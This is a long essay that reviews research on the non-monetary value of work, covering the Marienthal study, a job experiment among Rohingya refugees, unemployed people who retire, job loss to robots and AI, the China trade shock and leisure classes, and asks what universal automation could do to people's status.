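The Austrian village of Marienthal grew up around a textile factory that closed at the start of the Depression. When the social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in 1931 and 1932, about three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The employment service has since tried a job guarantee there.

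The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men dawdled in the street and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Women still had homes to run, so the researchers thought they had lost their wages but not really their work. Some still missed the factory badly. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one as saying that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

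In a 1981 article, Jahoda listed five things that employment provides besides pay. It structures the day, brings regular contact with people outside the family, involves people in goals larger than their own, gives them status and identity, and keeps them active. The Marienthal study cannot show how much each one matters, because the families there lost all five together and also became very poor.

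### Paid work against equal cash

Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of money in the Bangladeshi camps that house Rohingya refugees, who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Refugees there cannot legally take jobs, and only 11 per cent of the sample had worked in the previous month.

The researchers divided 745 people at random into three groups. One group got a part-time job for eight weeks. Another got the same money for answering a five-minute survey each week, and the third, a comparison group, got a small fee for the same survey. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average. Workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, so that aid organisations could plan their services better.

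| | Comparison group | Cash | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 165 | 165 | 415 |
| Weekly payment | 50 taka | 450 taka | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Effect on well-being index | – | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| Effect on own rank in the family (standard deviations) | – | −0.06 | +0.11 |

The well-being index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, a sense of control and a sense of stability. Cash alone raised the index by an amount that could easily be due to chance, although life satisfaction rose both for people given only cash and for people given a job. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). That is almost as large as the difference in depression between refugees who had lost somebody close to them in the violence and those who had not.

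After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. They drew the wage at random, so anyone who overstated their minimum could lose the work. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 per cent would do so even if it meant giving up 200 taka they could earn by answering a short survey. The average refugee had roughly that much in savings.

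Hussam and colleagues then tried to find out why the job helped. The job hardly changed people's social lives, since workers had only about half a conversation a day more than people who got cash, and the average refugee already had 14. Routine did not seem to explain the benefit either, because workers who got a calendar with all their working days marked did as well as those who learned their schedule week by week. People who had been idle longer at the start did not benefit more.

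The clearest difference was in how people thought they ranked at home. Participants imagined the most respected and valuable person in their family as a 10 and placed themselves on that scale. People given a job ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people given cash. Nearly all of this difference came from men, whose ranking rose when they worked and fell when they received only money. Women's ranking rose in both cases.

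A similar question about rank in the community showed a smaller gain, which mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for rank in the family. They warn that their question may have missed forms of prestige that words like "respect" and "value" do not capture. The experiment therefore supports the claim that work gives men standing in their families, at least in their own eyes, but offers little evidence that it gives them standing outside the family. The job was also unusually pleasant, with light work and a patient employer, and women needed their husbands' permission to take part.

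### Unemployed people who retire

A more direct test would follow people whose status changes while their daily life does not. Retirement comes close for people who are already out of work, because their days stay much the same but nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used a yearly German survey from 1984 to 2009 to follow 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job.

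When long-term unemployed people retired, their life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while that of people who had jobs stayed at 7.2. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a comparison in which this increase is about twice as large as the one newlyweds report.

Income explains little of the rise in life satisfaction when unemployed people retire, because their income rose by only about 6 per cent on average. After allowing for income, health and other circumstances, Hetschko and colleagues found that unemployed men with no earlier long spell out of work gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. Women with no such spell gained almost nothing, while women who had one gained about as much as the men. The published version, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), found a larger gain where outside circumstances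 forced people to retire, which makes it less likely that the gain came from people retiring when they already felt better.

The proposed explanation comes from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that people's well-being depends partly on meeting the norms of the social category they belong to. Able-bodied adults of working age are expected to have a job, and an unemployed person breaks this norm every day. Retirement moves the person, still jobless, into a category whose members are not expected to work.

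An earlier study by Knabe and colleagues fits this account. They found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs, because they spent more of it on pleasant activities, but were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Unemployed people seem to suffer more when they compare their life with what they think it should be than they do from hour to hour.

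Hetschko and colleagues go further and call the broken norm "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. This is too strong, because retirement also ends job applications and replaces a benefit that may have conditions with a secure pension. People who had been looking for work gained about 0.4 points more when they retired than those who had not, though that estimate is imprecise.

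The size of the gain also casts doubt on whether the norm explains all of it. The researchers could follow 258 people from their last job into unemployment and then retirement. Their satisfaction was 6.31 in the job, 6.25 while they were unemployed and 6.61 after they retired. If the norm were the only cause, their satisfaction should have returned to the level they had as workers. They ended up above it, so some of them probably gained from being free of poor jobs as well as of blame.

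### Places where unemployment is common

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm, it should hurt less where many people break it. The economist Andrew Clark tested this in 2003 with a British survey that interviewed the same people every year. According to Hetschko and colleagues, he found that the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions with higher unemployment. The gap was also smaller when a partner or someone else in the household was unemployed. Clark found the pattern mainly among men. Other researchers have since found similar patterns in Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany.

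A smaller gap does not prove that the unemployed feel less judged. Workers in a region with high unemployment may worry about their own jobs, which would narrow the gap by making them less happy. Unemployed people there may also have more company during the day. Where jobs are scarce, more of the unemployed lost work through bad luck, and these people may have been happier to begin with.

The economists Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive avoided some of these problems by measuring the norm itself. They used the results of a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits, assuming that communities that voted for the cut had a stricter work ethic. The gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs was smaller where the work ethic was weaker. The communities may still differ in other ways, but worries about job security do not explain the result as easily.

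Retiring does not much change an unemployed person's time structure, activity or company, and a town's vote does not change them either. Differences in expectations are therefore the simplest explanation for both patterns. Neither study directly measures what neighbours think of an unemployed person, but infers it from how satisfied that person is.

### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners can give up work without losing income, so they offer a test of whether people value work for more than its pay. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao found that about 85 per cent of 117 American winners had kept working. Swedish records show a similar attachment to work. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini and colleagues found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1 per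 cent of the prize, so a winner of a million kronor would earn roughly 11,000 kronor less a year.

These figures don't show that winners kept their jobs for the status. Many prizes are too small to live on for decades, and some winners may have liked their jobs. They also won in a society where nearly everyone else still worked.

Jacobs uses a formula that makes the possible reasons explicit. The guaranteed income T at which a worker is just willing to leave a job is

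T = M + (N_W − N_O)/α,

where M is the worker's pay, N_W is the value of the purpose, company and status the job provides, N_O is the value of what the worker could get of these outside it, and α is how much the worker values an extra unit of money. If the non-monetary rewards of a job are worth 15 more than those outside it, a worker who earns 100 would ask for 115.

In Jacobs's survey, three-quarters of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their full salary, and slightly more than half would leave for 80 per cent of it. One in five would refuse even 120 per cent. Low earners refused about as often (21 per cent) as high earners (22 per cent), so strong attachment to a job is not limited to the well paid. Many respondents planned to look for another job, so accepting the offer would not necessarily mean giving up work.

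The answers also vary by country. About 10 per cent of classified workers in Britain and the United States valued their job mainly for status, compared with 22 per cent in Denmark. The figure for India was 27 per cent, but the Indian sample consisted mostly of urban graduates.

Interviews show in more detail how people's attachments to work differ. For *What Work Means* (2024), the anthropologist Claudia Strauss interviewed unemployed people in southern California, from day labourers to corporate managers. Some lived for their work. Others believed in working conscientiously but wanted time for the rest of life, and many had enjoyed their jobs without making them central to their identity. Strauss also found that men and women had different ideas about being the breadwinner, which matches the male pattern in the camps.

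In some working communities, jobs have given people almost no standing. Asterisk describes the sociologist Herbert Gans's study of Italian Americans in the West End of Boston in 1957 and 1958. Most of the men had insecure manual jobs and worked just enough to support their families and social life. They liked to show off their talent for conversation, but never their work. Loyalty to a close group of relatives and friends counted most, and people who aimed for a white-collar career lost standing. This kind of standing depended on knowing the same few people since childhood, so it could not give anyone a position among strangers.

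Stevenson cites a 2021 study by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans in which lower-income Americans reported a greater sense of purpose after they retired. Most of the gain was among people who had left jobs they disliked. The German men were also more satisfied as pensioners than they had been at work. So how much unemployment hurts people is a poor guide to how good their jobs were, because a person can dislike a job and still feel ashamed of not having one.

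### Losing a job to a machine

The studies so far mostly concern people who lost work for ordinary reasons, such as a factory closure or a recession. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that losing work to a machine feels different. They ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, mostly asking them to imagine a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots.

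*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 per cent of participants preferred human replacements to robots when they imagined other people losing their jobs, but only 40 per cent did when they imagined losing their own. Their feelings followed the same pattern, with more sadness, anger and frustration at being replaced by a person than by a robot.

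Granulo and colleagues' explanation is that people compare themselves with other people much more than with machines, so a human successor suggests to them that they were not good enough. TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the threat to self-worth was also smaller when the new employee relied on technology such as AI. The pattern also appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs, which makes it less likely to be a product of imagined scenarios.

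Participants, however, saw robots as a greater threat than other workers to their economic future. Rotterdam School of Management quotes the explanation that the gap in ability between a person and a robot may be permanent, whereas a worker who loses a job to another worker can hope to catch up.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-self or pro-social?*, compared replacement by AI with replacement by people in five experiments with 850 participants. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* reports that being replaced by AI threatened people's sense of control, while being replaced by another person threatened their sense of belonging. In one comparison, 41.8 per cent of participants replaced by AI chose a product with a large logo, against 23.9 per cent of those replaced by people. Those replaced by AI also gave less to charity, $7.19 on average against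 $10.30. The difference in spending largely disappeared when participants first wrote about values that mattered to them, such as family or public service.

Buying large logos is a way to claim status, so a person who loses a job to AI may still feel a need to recover some status. The threat to that person's identity may also be substantial, even if being replaced by a human would be worse. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats workers' belief that AI may replace them as an important source of threat to their identity at work. But unlike the study by Granulo and colleagues, it does not compare AI with human successors.

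PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes research in which the threat of robots increased people's preference for hierarchies. The researchers' explanation is again a loss of control, since a clear ranking makes the social world more predictable. If this effect lasts, automation could make people care more about rank while taking away a common way of earning it.

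### If everyone lost work at once

Almost all of this evidence comes from societies in which most adults have a job or are expected to have one, and full automation might change that norm. The German figures give a rough idea of how much that could help. The long-term unemployed were 1.05 points less satisfied than people with jobs before retirement and 0.69 points less satisfied afterwards, so about a third of the gap closed when they were no longer expected to work. Much of the rest probably had nothing to do with unemployment, because the smaller group of 258 had already been about a point less satisfied than other workers while they still had jobs.

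Granulo and colleagues' results also give reason for hope. Someone who loses a job while the neighbours keep theirs has to wonder what the neighbours did better. If machines replaced all of them, that person would have no human successor or luckier neighbour to compare themselves with. The economic threat would remain, but a secure income could remove much of it.

However, the norm of working does not seem to fade as soon as most people are out of work. Most people in Marienthal were unemployed, and they were still demoralised. Hardly anyone in the Rohingya camps had a job, yet men who got one felt that they mattered more to their families, while men who got only money felt, if anything, that they mattered less. Both communities were poor, and the Rohingya had also been through the trauma of flight, so they are imperfect evidence about a rich society without work. Still, both suggest that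 people keep the norm from their earlier lives and judge themselves by it even when they have no chance of meeting it.

The regional studies cannot show how long this would last. They compare places with somewhat higher or lower unemployment, and most people had jobs even where unemployment was highest. A result from places where one adult in seven is out of work may not hold in a country where nineteen in twenty are.

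Hetschko and colleagues suggest that hope delays adjustment to unemployment. They argue that people adapt better to widowhood because a widow cannot get her husband back, while an unemployed person might still find a job and so keeps wanting one. On this view, a half-automated economy could be harder on people than a fully automated one. The few remaining jobs would be more prestigious because they were rare, and people who failed to get one would keep blaming themselves. If nobody could hope for a job, people might stop wanting one, as pensioners do.

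Pensioners have advantages that the jobless of an automated economy might lack, though. Everyone reaches retirement age, so having no job at 67 does not mark anyone out. Most people also think of a pension as something they have earned. Germany's rules for early retirement through unemployment required at least 15 years of insurance contributions and, from 1992, contributions in eight of the previous ten years. A 25-year-old on a basic income could not point to a similar record, and taxpayers who still worked might resent paying for that income. A norm that excused everyone from working would be easier to create than one that excused only the people machines had replaced first.

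In Jacobs's formula, a change in norms would raise N_O, the value of what people can get outside work. Status is probably the part of N_O that could rise most, because it depends on what other people think. Purpose may be harder to replace. In the camps, workers' well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they last worked, even though they still had the job. Being known as employed was not enough, so they seem to have gained something from doing the work itself. A more tolerant public could stop people feeling ashamed of having no job without giving them anything useful to do.

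The first generation without work would remember when people were expected to have jobs, and could still tell strangers what they used to do. Their children wouldn't be breaking a norm by not working, but they would have no former occupation to mention.

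## What happened where respected jobs disappeared

Many towns and groups of workers have lost the jobs that earned them respect while people elsewhere kept theirs. Because no country has lost most of its jobs, these cases are the closest available test of what happens to people's status when work disappears.

### American towns that lost factory jobs

In his 1996 book *When Work Disappears*, the sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that joblessness did more harm to poor black neighbourhoods than poverty did. As factory work disappeared, fewer young men could support a family, fewer couples married, and crime and welfare dependence grew. It is hard to prove that job loss caused these problems, because employers may also avoid places that already have them.

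In *When Work Disappears*, which shares its title with Wilson's book, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) therefore looked for job losses that the towns had not caused. They measured how exposed each of 722 local labour markets on the American mainland was to the growth of Chinese imports after China's market reforms. If 10 per cent of an area's workers made furniture and Chinese imports grew by 20 per cent of the American furniture market, furniture added 2 points to that area's exposure. They also allowed for how much manufacturing each area had at the start, so the remaining differences came from which goods it happened to make.

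Imports might still have grown because American furniture makers were failing for reasons unrelated to China. To rule this out, the researchers predicted American imports from China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. A badly run factory in North Carolina would not make Germans buy more Chinese furniture, so the predicted imports should reflect changes in China. The researchers also looked at the 1980s, before the imports arrived, and found no similar job losses in the areas that suffered later.

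Exposure rose by about one point per decade in the average area between 1990 and 2014. Each point reduced the share of people aged 18 to 39 with manufacturing jobs by about one percentage point, for both men and women. Men also lost more jobs outside manufacturing, so their employment and earnings fell relative to women's. Among people aged 18 to 25, women who lost work mostly went into education, while more men neither worked nor studied.

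The researchers then separated competition that affected men's jobs from competition that affected women's. The table shows the effect of one point of exposure, in percentage points for every outcome except births.

| Outcome | Overall | Men's jobs hit | Women's jobs hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
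| Mothers who are unmarried | +0.5 | +3.3 | −2.6 |
| Children in poor households | +0.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 |

Where women lost jobs, marriage became more common, perhaps partly because women without a wage had more need of a husband's. If only household income mattered, the loss of a woman's job should have done harm too, so men's position relative to women seems to matter. Weber also counted who marries whom as a sign of status, and by that sign the men in these areas lost some. But a man's wage affects his marriage prospects as well as how much others respect him, and Autor and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate men's loss relative to women from their loss in absolute terms.

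The researchers estimate that competition from China accounts for 3.9 of the 7.2 percentage points by which young men's employment fell, but only 2.4 of the 16.7 points by which marriage fell among young women. They leave open whether new jobs would reverse the damage. In a study they cite of regions that had an oil and gas fracking boom in the 2000s, births rose but marriage did not recover.

### How men without degrees rank themselves

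Marriage is only indirect evidence of status. The International Social Survey Programme, a group of national surveys with shared questions, measures status more directly by asking people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the bottom to the top of society. *The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) uses these answers to compare men aged 30 to 65 without a college education with the average person in 12 democracies. In all but two countries, these men ranked themselves lower relative to the average around 2014 than they had around 1990. Women with the same schooling rose relative to these men, and by 2014 ranked themselves higher than the men in five countries, including Germany and the United States.

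Gidron and Hall think that economic and cultural changes combined. Secure, well-paid jobs for people with few qualifications became scarcer, while public esteem shifted from hard work towards skill and enterprise. Some men had also relied on the belief that they ranked above women.

The researchers also found that people who ranked themselves low were more likely to vote for the populist right, meaning parties that set a pure people against a corrupt elite and make ethnic or nationalist appeals. In 15 countries in 2009, the predicted chance of such a vote was about 6 per cent for people at a medium-high place on the ladder and about 11 per cent for people at a medium-low place with similar jobs, education and income. The researchers acknowledge that this association cannot establish a cause.

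Researchers disagree about whether this decline happened. Oesch and Vigna (2021), in *A Decline in the Social Status of the Working Class?*, used every round of the same survey from 1987 to 2017 for eight countries. Unskilled workers ranked themselves lowest in both the 1990s and the 2010s, but their ranking did not generally fall. In most countries the gap between them and the upper-middle class did not widen, and in the United States it seems to have narrowed. Hungary was the clearest exception.

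Part of the disagreement may come from comparing people's answers with the average. Suppose graduates always place themselves at 7 and everyone else at 5. If graduates grow from 20 to 40 per cent of adults, the average rises from 5.4 to 5.8, and non-graduates fall from 93 to 86 per cent of the average without changing their answers. Their rank has fallen in one sense, because the share of adults above them has doubled. But this effect would not explain why women with the same schooling gained on the men.

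Workers may notice the loss of status more when they compare their jobs with their fathers'. In Britain, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and the United States, unskilled workers rated their job's status lower relative to their father's in 2009 than in the 1990s. Oesch and Vigna treat this result as tentative because the samples were small.

### Workers who still have the job

People can also fear losing status before they lose a job. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied people in routine jobs, the repetitive factory and office work that computers and machines can most easily take over. Such jobs make up about 25 to 30 per cent of employment in rich democracies and long brought respect and a decent living. Most of the workers were not laid off, and many stayed until they retired. The occupations shrank largely because employers hired fewer new workers.

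Kurer tracked individual people's careers and votes in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who stayed in shrinking occupations were drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. According to a seminar summary of an earlier version, support for these parties faded once voters left routine work. *Who Is Left Behind?* similarly distinguishes losing economic rank from simply having less money in Western Europe, and links radical-right support to the loss of rank.

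This suggests that a society could face the political effects of status loss while most people still had work. Kurer concludes that traditional welfare policy might do little to stop the populist right. That seems plausible for people who fear a loss of rank, since welfare benefits replace only income. It is less true of people who have already lost their jobs and want economic help.

### Deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide

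Among white Americans aged 50 to 54 with no more than a high-school education, deaths rose from 722 per 100,000 in 1999 to 927 in 2015. Case and Deaton (2017), in *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century*, traced much of the increase in white midlife mortality to drugs, alcohol and suicide, which they called "deaths of despair". Over the same period, the death rate for black Americans of that age, with all levels of education combined, fell from 945 to 703.

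Case and Deaton argued that income alone could not explain this. Black and Hispanic Americans' incomes had done no better than whites' incomes, yet their death rates had fallen. European incomes diverged sharply after the 2008 financial crisis without a matching divergence in deaths. Case and Deaton proposed instead that disadvantage builds up over a lifetime. Less educated whites entered a worse job market with each generation, and the damage spread to marriage, family life and health. If so, better jobs or higher benefits would take many years to lower the death rate. Case and Deaton thought that opioid prescriptions had made the epidemic much worse but had not started it.

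In *Living and Dying in America* (Ruhm, 2021), the economist Christopher Ruhm doubts that deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide belong together. Accidental drug deaths made up 78 per cent of the combined rise among white men aged 25 to 54 between 1999 and 2018, and 73 per cent among white women. Deaths from liver disease, the measure of alcohol deaths, hardly rose among the men. The recession of 2008 and 2009 barely changed the trend. Ruhm thinks the word "despair" assumes a cause that researchers still have to prove.

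Race is another difficulty for the theory, because black Americans were poorer and had also lost factory work. In a later book that Ruhm reviews, Case and Deaton reply that whether people's lives are improving or worsening may matter more than how well off they are, since black Americans' lives were improving in many ways while those of less educated whites were getting worse. They add that black city neighbourhoods had already lost their factories and suffered a crack cocaine epidemic in the 1980s. But from about 2014, when the very strong opioid fentanyl spread, deaths also rose quickly among black Americans without a degree. The spread of a deadlier drug explains that timing better than a sudden loss of hope would.

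Economic decline seems to have made some places more vulnerable. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, each point of exposure added about 64 more deaths per 100,000 among young men than among young women over a decade. Drugs, alcohol, HIV/AIDS and homicide accounted for most of these deaths. Suicide, the cause most directly linked to despair, did not contribute. *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* describes the wider American research as mixed, particularly on whether economic trouble leads to opioid use or the reverse. I think job loss probably helps explain where people were at risk, but the drugs on sale explain much of how many died, so the death toll is a poor measure of lost status.

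### The comparison with colonised societies

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI matches human abilities and owners no longer need other people's work. He calls the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent.

Carvalho suggests that automation could make human abilities collapse even if the machines stopped improving. A student who reads that an AI system now beats 85 per cent of entrants in coding competitions has less reason to learn to code. The next generation then has fewer skilled people and fewer adults to learn from, which gives firms more reason to automate. If many adults in a neighbourhood lose work, children there also see fewer examples of punctuality and persistence.

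Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families, and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Communities lost their role models as well as their livelihoods. Many developed serious problems such as addiction, and their members struggled both to join the new economy and to continue the old way of life.

The comparison holds best when a whole system of esteem is lost. A community that can no longer hunt or hold its ceremonies also loses its occasions for honouring good hunters and elders, and its children grow up without seeing what earlier generations admired. Something similar could happen if nobody needed engineers, electricians or teachers. The young men in import-exposed areas who neither worked nor studied are a much milder example. Young women in the same areas went back to school, however, so losing jobs does not always lead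 people to stop learning.

The comparison is weakest on force, because colonisers seized what people lived on and suppressed what they valued, whereas a machine that makes better chairs doesn't stop anyone from making chairs. Citizens of an automated country could keep their homes, children, languages and festivals, and receive an income. Carvalho shares L Rudolf L's worry that elites would stop looking after people they no longer needed, and adds that elites could use AI to suppress protest. The comparison therefore depends on a collapse of democracy as well as on the end of work. Carvalho's less extreme example, the samurai, is closer to automation, because modern rifles in the hands of conscripted peasants made a respected skill, swordsmanship, obsolete.

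### Losing work while others keep it

Except in the colonial case, the people in this evidence became worse off while most others around them still worked. The evidence may therefore exaggerate the harm of universal job loss, when nobody would have employed neighbours to compare themselves with. The marriage figures suggest how much relative loss matters. The estimates imply that marriage would have declined by about 0.8 points if a point of import competition had fallen equally on men's and women's jobs, compared with 3.6 when it fell only on men's. The affected areas also became poorer, which a rich automated country could avoid.

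The evidence could also understate the harm, because the losses were partial. Chinese competition lowered young men's employment by about four points over 24 years, and most men in the affected areas kept working. Those who didn't could move, train for another occupation or live partly on a partner's wage. Taxes from regions that still had work helped pay for their benefits and their children's schools. Young women who returned to education could expect employers to want their qualifications. Under full automation, further study would no longer lead to a job, and people could not move to a region that still had work.

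## Groups that held status without paid work

Some groups have held high status for generations without earning it through a job, and several looked down on anyone who needed one. They show what can determine status when jobs do not. But almost all of them lived among people who worked for a living, and most lived partly off those people's work.

### When idleness was the mark of rank

The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), argued that wealth brings esteem only when other people can see it. For much of history, he thought, the clearest way to show wealth was to do no productive work. A person who laboured evidently had a master or needed the money, so people came to see labour as shameful in itself. Leisure in his sense could be active, and he listed government, war, sport and religious ceremony as the usual occupations of the leisure class.

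People saw only part of a gentleman's day, so he also needed proof that he spent the rest at leisure. Manners and learning served well because they earned nothing and took years to acquire, whereas a shopkeeper could buy a gentleman's coat in an afternoon. Veblen's examples include knowledge of dead languages, correct spelling and racehorses.

People without property could share in this kind of status only by depending on someone who had property. Some gentlemen inherited the duty not to work but not enough money to live on, so they attached themselves to rich patrons as courtiers. In the middle class of Veblen's time, husbands worked hard while their wives displayed leisure on behalf of the household. Manual workers could not avoid labour, so they took pride in doing it well, which was often the only way they could compete for status.

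Veblen wrote partly as a satirist and offered little data. Gershuny (2005), in *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class*, asks whether Victorian wives were really idle or would have called themselves busy with good works and social duties. This doubt does not undermine Veblen's central idea that idleness could mark rank only because most people could not afford it. If machines did the work and everyone had an income, anyone could be idle, so idleness would no longer mark rank. Latin would still take years to learn, but everyone would have the time, so knowing it well would be a sign of talent or persistence more than wealth.

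### How hard work became a mark of rank

Contempt for work is much older than the gentlemen Veblen described. Bellezza (2024), in *How Busyness Became the New Status Symbol*, notes that free men in ancient Greece despised labour and that rich Romans prized their freedom from it. The magazine editor Clara Collier, in a 2026 essay in Asterisk, traces the modern work ethic to eighteenth-century England and says it grew much stronger in nineteenth-century America. She quotes the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who noticed that American servants did not feel degraded by being paid, because everyone around them worked and even the President drew a salary. A rich American who only lived on his money would have had a bad reputation.

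Gershuny explains why the upper classes took up work. During the twentieth century, the incomes of the well-off came to depend more on skill, especially before the age of about 50. Unlike land or shares, a skill brings in income only if its owner works. Technology created more professional and technical jobs, and longer lives meant that children inherited later or not at all, so rich parents invested more in their children's education. Several of a gentleman's unpaid pursuits, such as politics, sport and running charities, also became well-paid careers, so the best jobs kept some of the honour once attached to leisure.

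Gershuny used British time diaries, in which people wrote down what they did through the day, to see whether working hours had changed accordingly. The table gives average minutes of paid work a day, including weekends, for men aged 20 to 60.

| Men's schooling | 1961 | 1983–84 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not complete secondary school | 447 | 307 | 315 |
| Completed secondary school or more | 365 | 337 | 341 |

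In 1961, better-educated men worked 82 minutes a day less than other men, but in 2001 they worked 26 minutes more. Better-educated women worked about as much as other women in 1961, but by 2001 they worked 67 minutes a day more.

Among men, the evidence for busy professionals is weaker than Gershuny's title suggests. Better-educated men worked 24 minutes a day less in 2001 than in 1961. They came to work longer than less-educated men because less-educated men's hours fell by more than two hours a day, and part of that fall came from men with no job. Diaries also don't record which activities others admired.

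In an experiment that Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan published in 2017, participants read about a 35-year-old man who either worked long hours with a full calendar or lived at leisure, and then rated his social status. Americans rated the busy man higher, while Italians rated the leisured man higher. The researchers explain the American result by arguing that long hours suggest a person has scarce abilities and is in demand. Bellezza adds that people admire long hours more where they believe in social mobility and think that hard work brings success, and that both beliefs are generally stronger in the United States than in continental Europe.

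Holthoff and Scheiben (2019), in *Conspicuous Consumption of Time*, repeated the research in Germany and added Facebook posts about leisure. Travel, cultural events and dining out gave a person even higher status than being busy at work. These pastimes take money as well as time, so participants may have admired the wealth they implied. Participants in the other experiments may also have inferred wealth, since an American who reads about a busy man may picture a lawyer and an Italian who reads about an idle one may picture an heir.

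If Gershuny is right about the cause, full automation could reverse the change. Skills would lose their market value, and the highest incomes would again come from property. Long hours would no longer show that a person was needed. The reversal might be slow, because admiration for long hours can outlast its cause. For decades, Elon Musk has been rich enough to stop working, yet he presents himself as working 80 to 100 hours a week. Bellezza sees a possible sign of change in young people who boast online about leaving their jobs, but warns that such trends may not last.

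### Collier's case against a world of relationships

Many hope that relationships would give people standing if jobs did not. Collier agrees that people can live meaningful lives without work, and says most people in history did so without a career or a calling. But she argues that they need the respect of their peers. Jobs let adults earn that respect by what they do, and without jobs it would again depend on family and group.

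In her account, this leads to exclusion. When a person's dignity comes from belonging to a group, each member's conduct reflects on all the others. Members therefore have a reason to watch one another, punish anyone who behaves differently and control who may join.

To show what people get from work, Collier cites a 2025 analysis of life stories from elderly Americans, which unemployed writers collected for the government in the late 1930s. Work featured in these stories as prominently as family and community life. The storytellers had valued their skills, pride in a job well done, and recognition from bosses and colleagues. The radio host Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago in the early 1970s. Many hated their jobs, but more because of condescension and spying than repetitive tasks, while the happiest felt respected, skilled and useful.

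Collier describes what happens without this source of respect in three otherwise very different groups: French courtiers, rich American wives and working-class Italian Americans.

### Versailles

The duke of Saint-Simon lived at the court of Louis XIV and wrote long memoirs of it. Collier finds him petty and obsessed with rank. He spent much of his life on lawsuits and quarrels over questions such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could keep a ceremonial hat on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else had come, and men coveted the honour of holding the candlestick at the king's bedtime ceremony.

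A single account by a disappointed duke is weak evidence, so Collier compares it with the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was open-minded, practical and an admirer of Voltaire. She describes the Russian court in much the same way, as a place of constant gossip about who was in favour. The historian Antoine Lilti studied the letters and other papers of the Paris salons, which are known for philosophical debate, and found mostly aristocrats exchanging political gossip.

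Under French law, a noble who took up a manual trade or kept a shop risked losing the privileges of nobility, so such work could not give nobles another source of status. Their income came largely from land that peasants farmed and from the crown, which taxed those peasants.

Collier adds a qualification from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, whose book *The Court Society* explains court etiquette as a product of a period when kings were turning a class of warriors into courtiers who had to control themselves. She concludes that a world without work would not inevitably lead to another Versailles, and that modern societies would start from a saner position.

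Elias's account also shows that courtiers competed for material rewards as well as esteem. The king handed out pensions, army commands and offices in the church and government, and a noble who stayed away from court could miss them. Nobles therefore had a practical reason to care who held the candlestick. Most French nobles never lived at court. Versailles is a better guide to a future in which a few owners give favours to everyone else than to one in which everybody has a secure income.

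### Upper-class women in an American city

*Women of the Upper Class* (Ostrander, 1984) reports on interviews with rich women in one part of the United States. The women had grown up not expecting to take a job, and only one of them had a job. The review journal *Contemporary Sociology* called the book the first research on such women to use systematic in-depth interviews. Collier considers it the best modern case study of a society built on relationships.

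They spent much of their time as volunteers on the boards of hospitals, charities, the opera and the symphony. The work consisted almost entirely of asking other rich people for money. About a third disliked it but thought it a social duty. Few cared much whether it achieved anything, and one said she was satisfied by the "illusion of being useful". Many wanted to keep paid staff and the people the organisations served from gaining too much influence.

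The women's standing came from their families, and they worked hard to preserve it. They belonged to the same exclusive clubs and took care that their children married suitable people. One woman from an equally grand family elsewhere still described herself as an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families.

Men of this class had once controlled membership more openly. According to the Victorian Web, London's gentlemen's clubs chose members by nomination and election. The clubs displayed candidates' names on a mantelpiece, and newspapers sometimes printed the results, so a rejected candidate could be embarrassed in front of much of London society.

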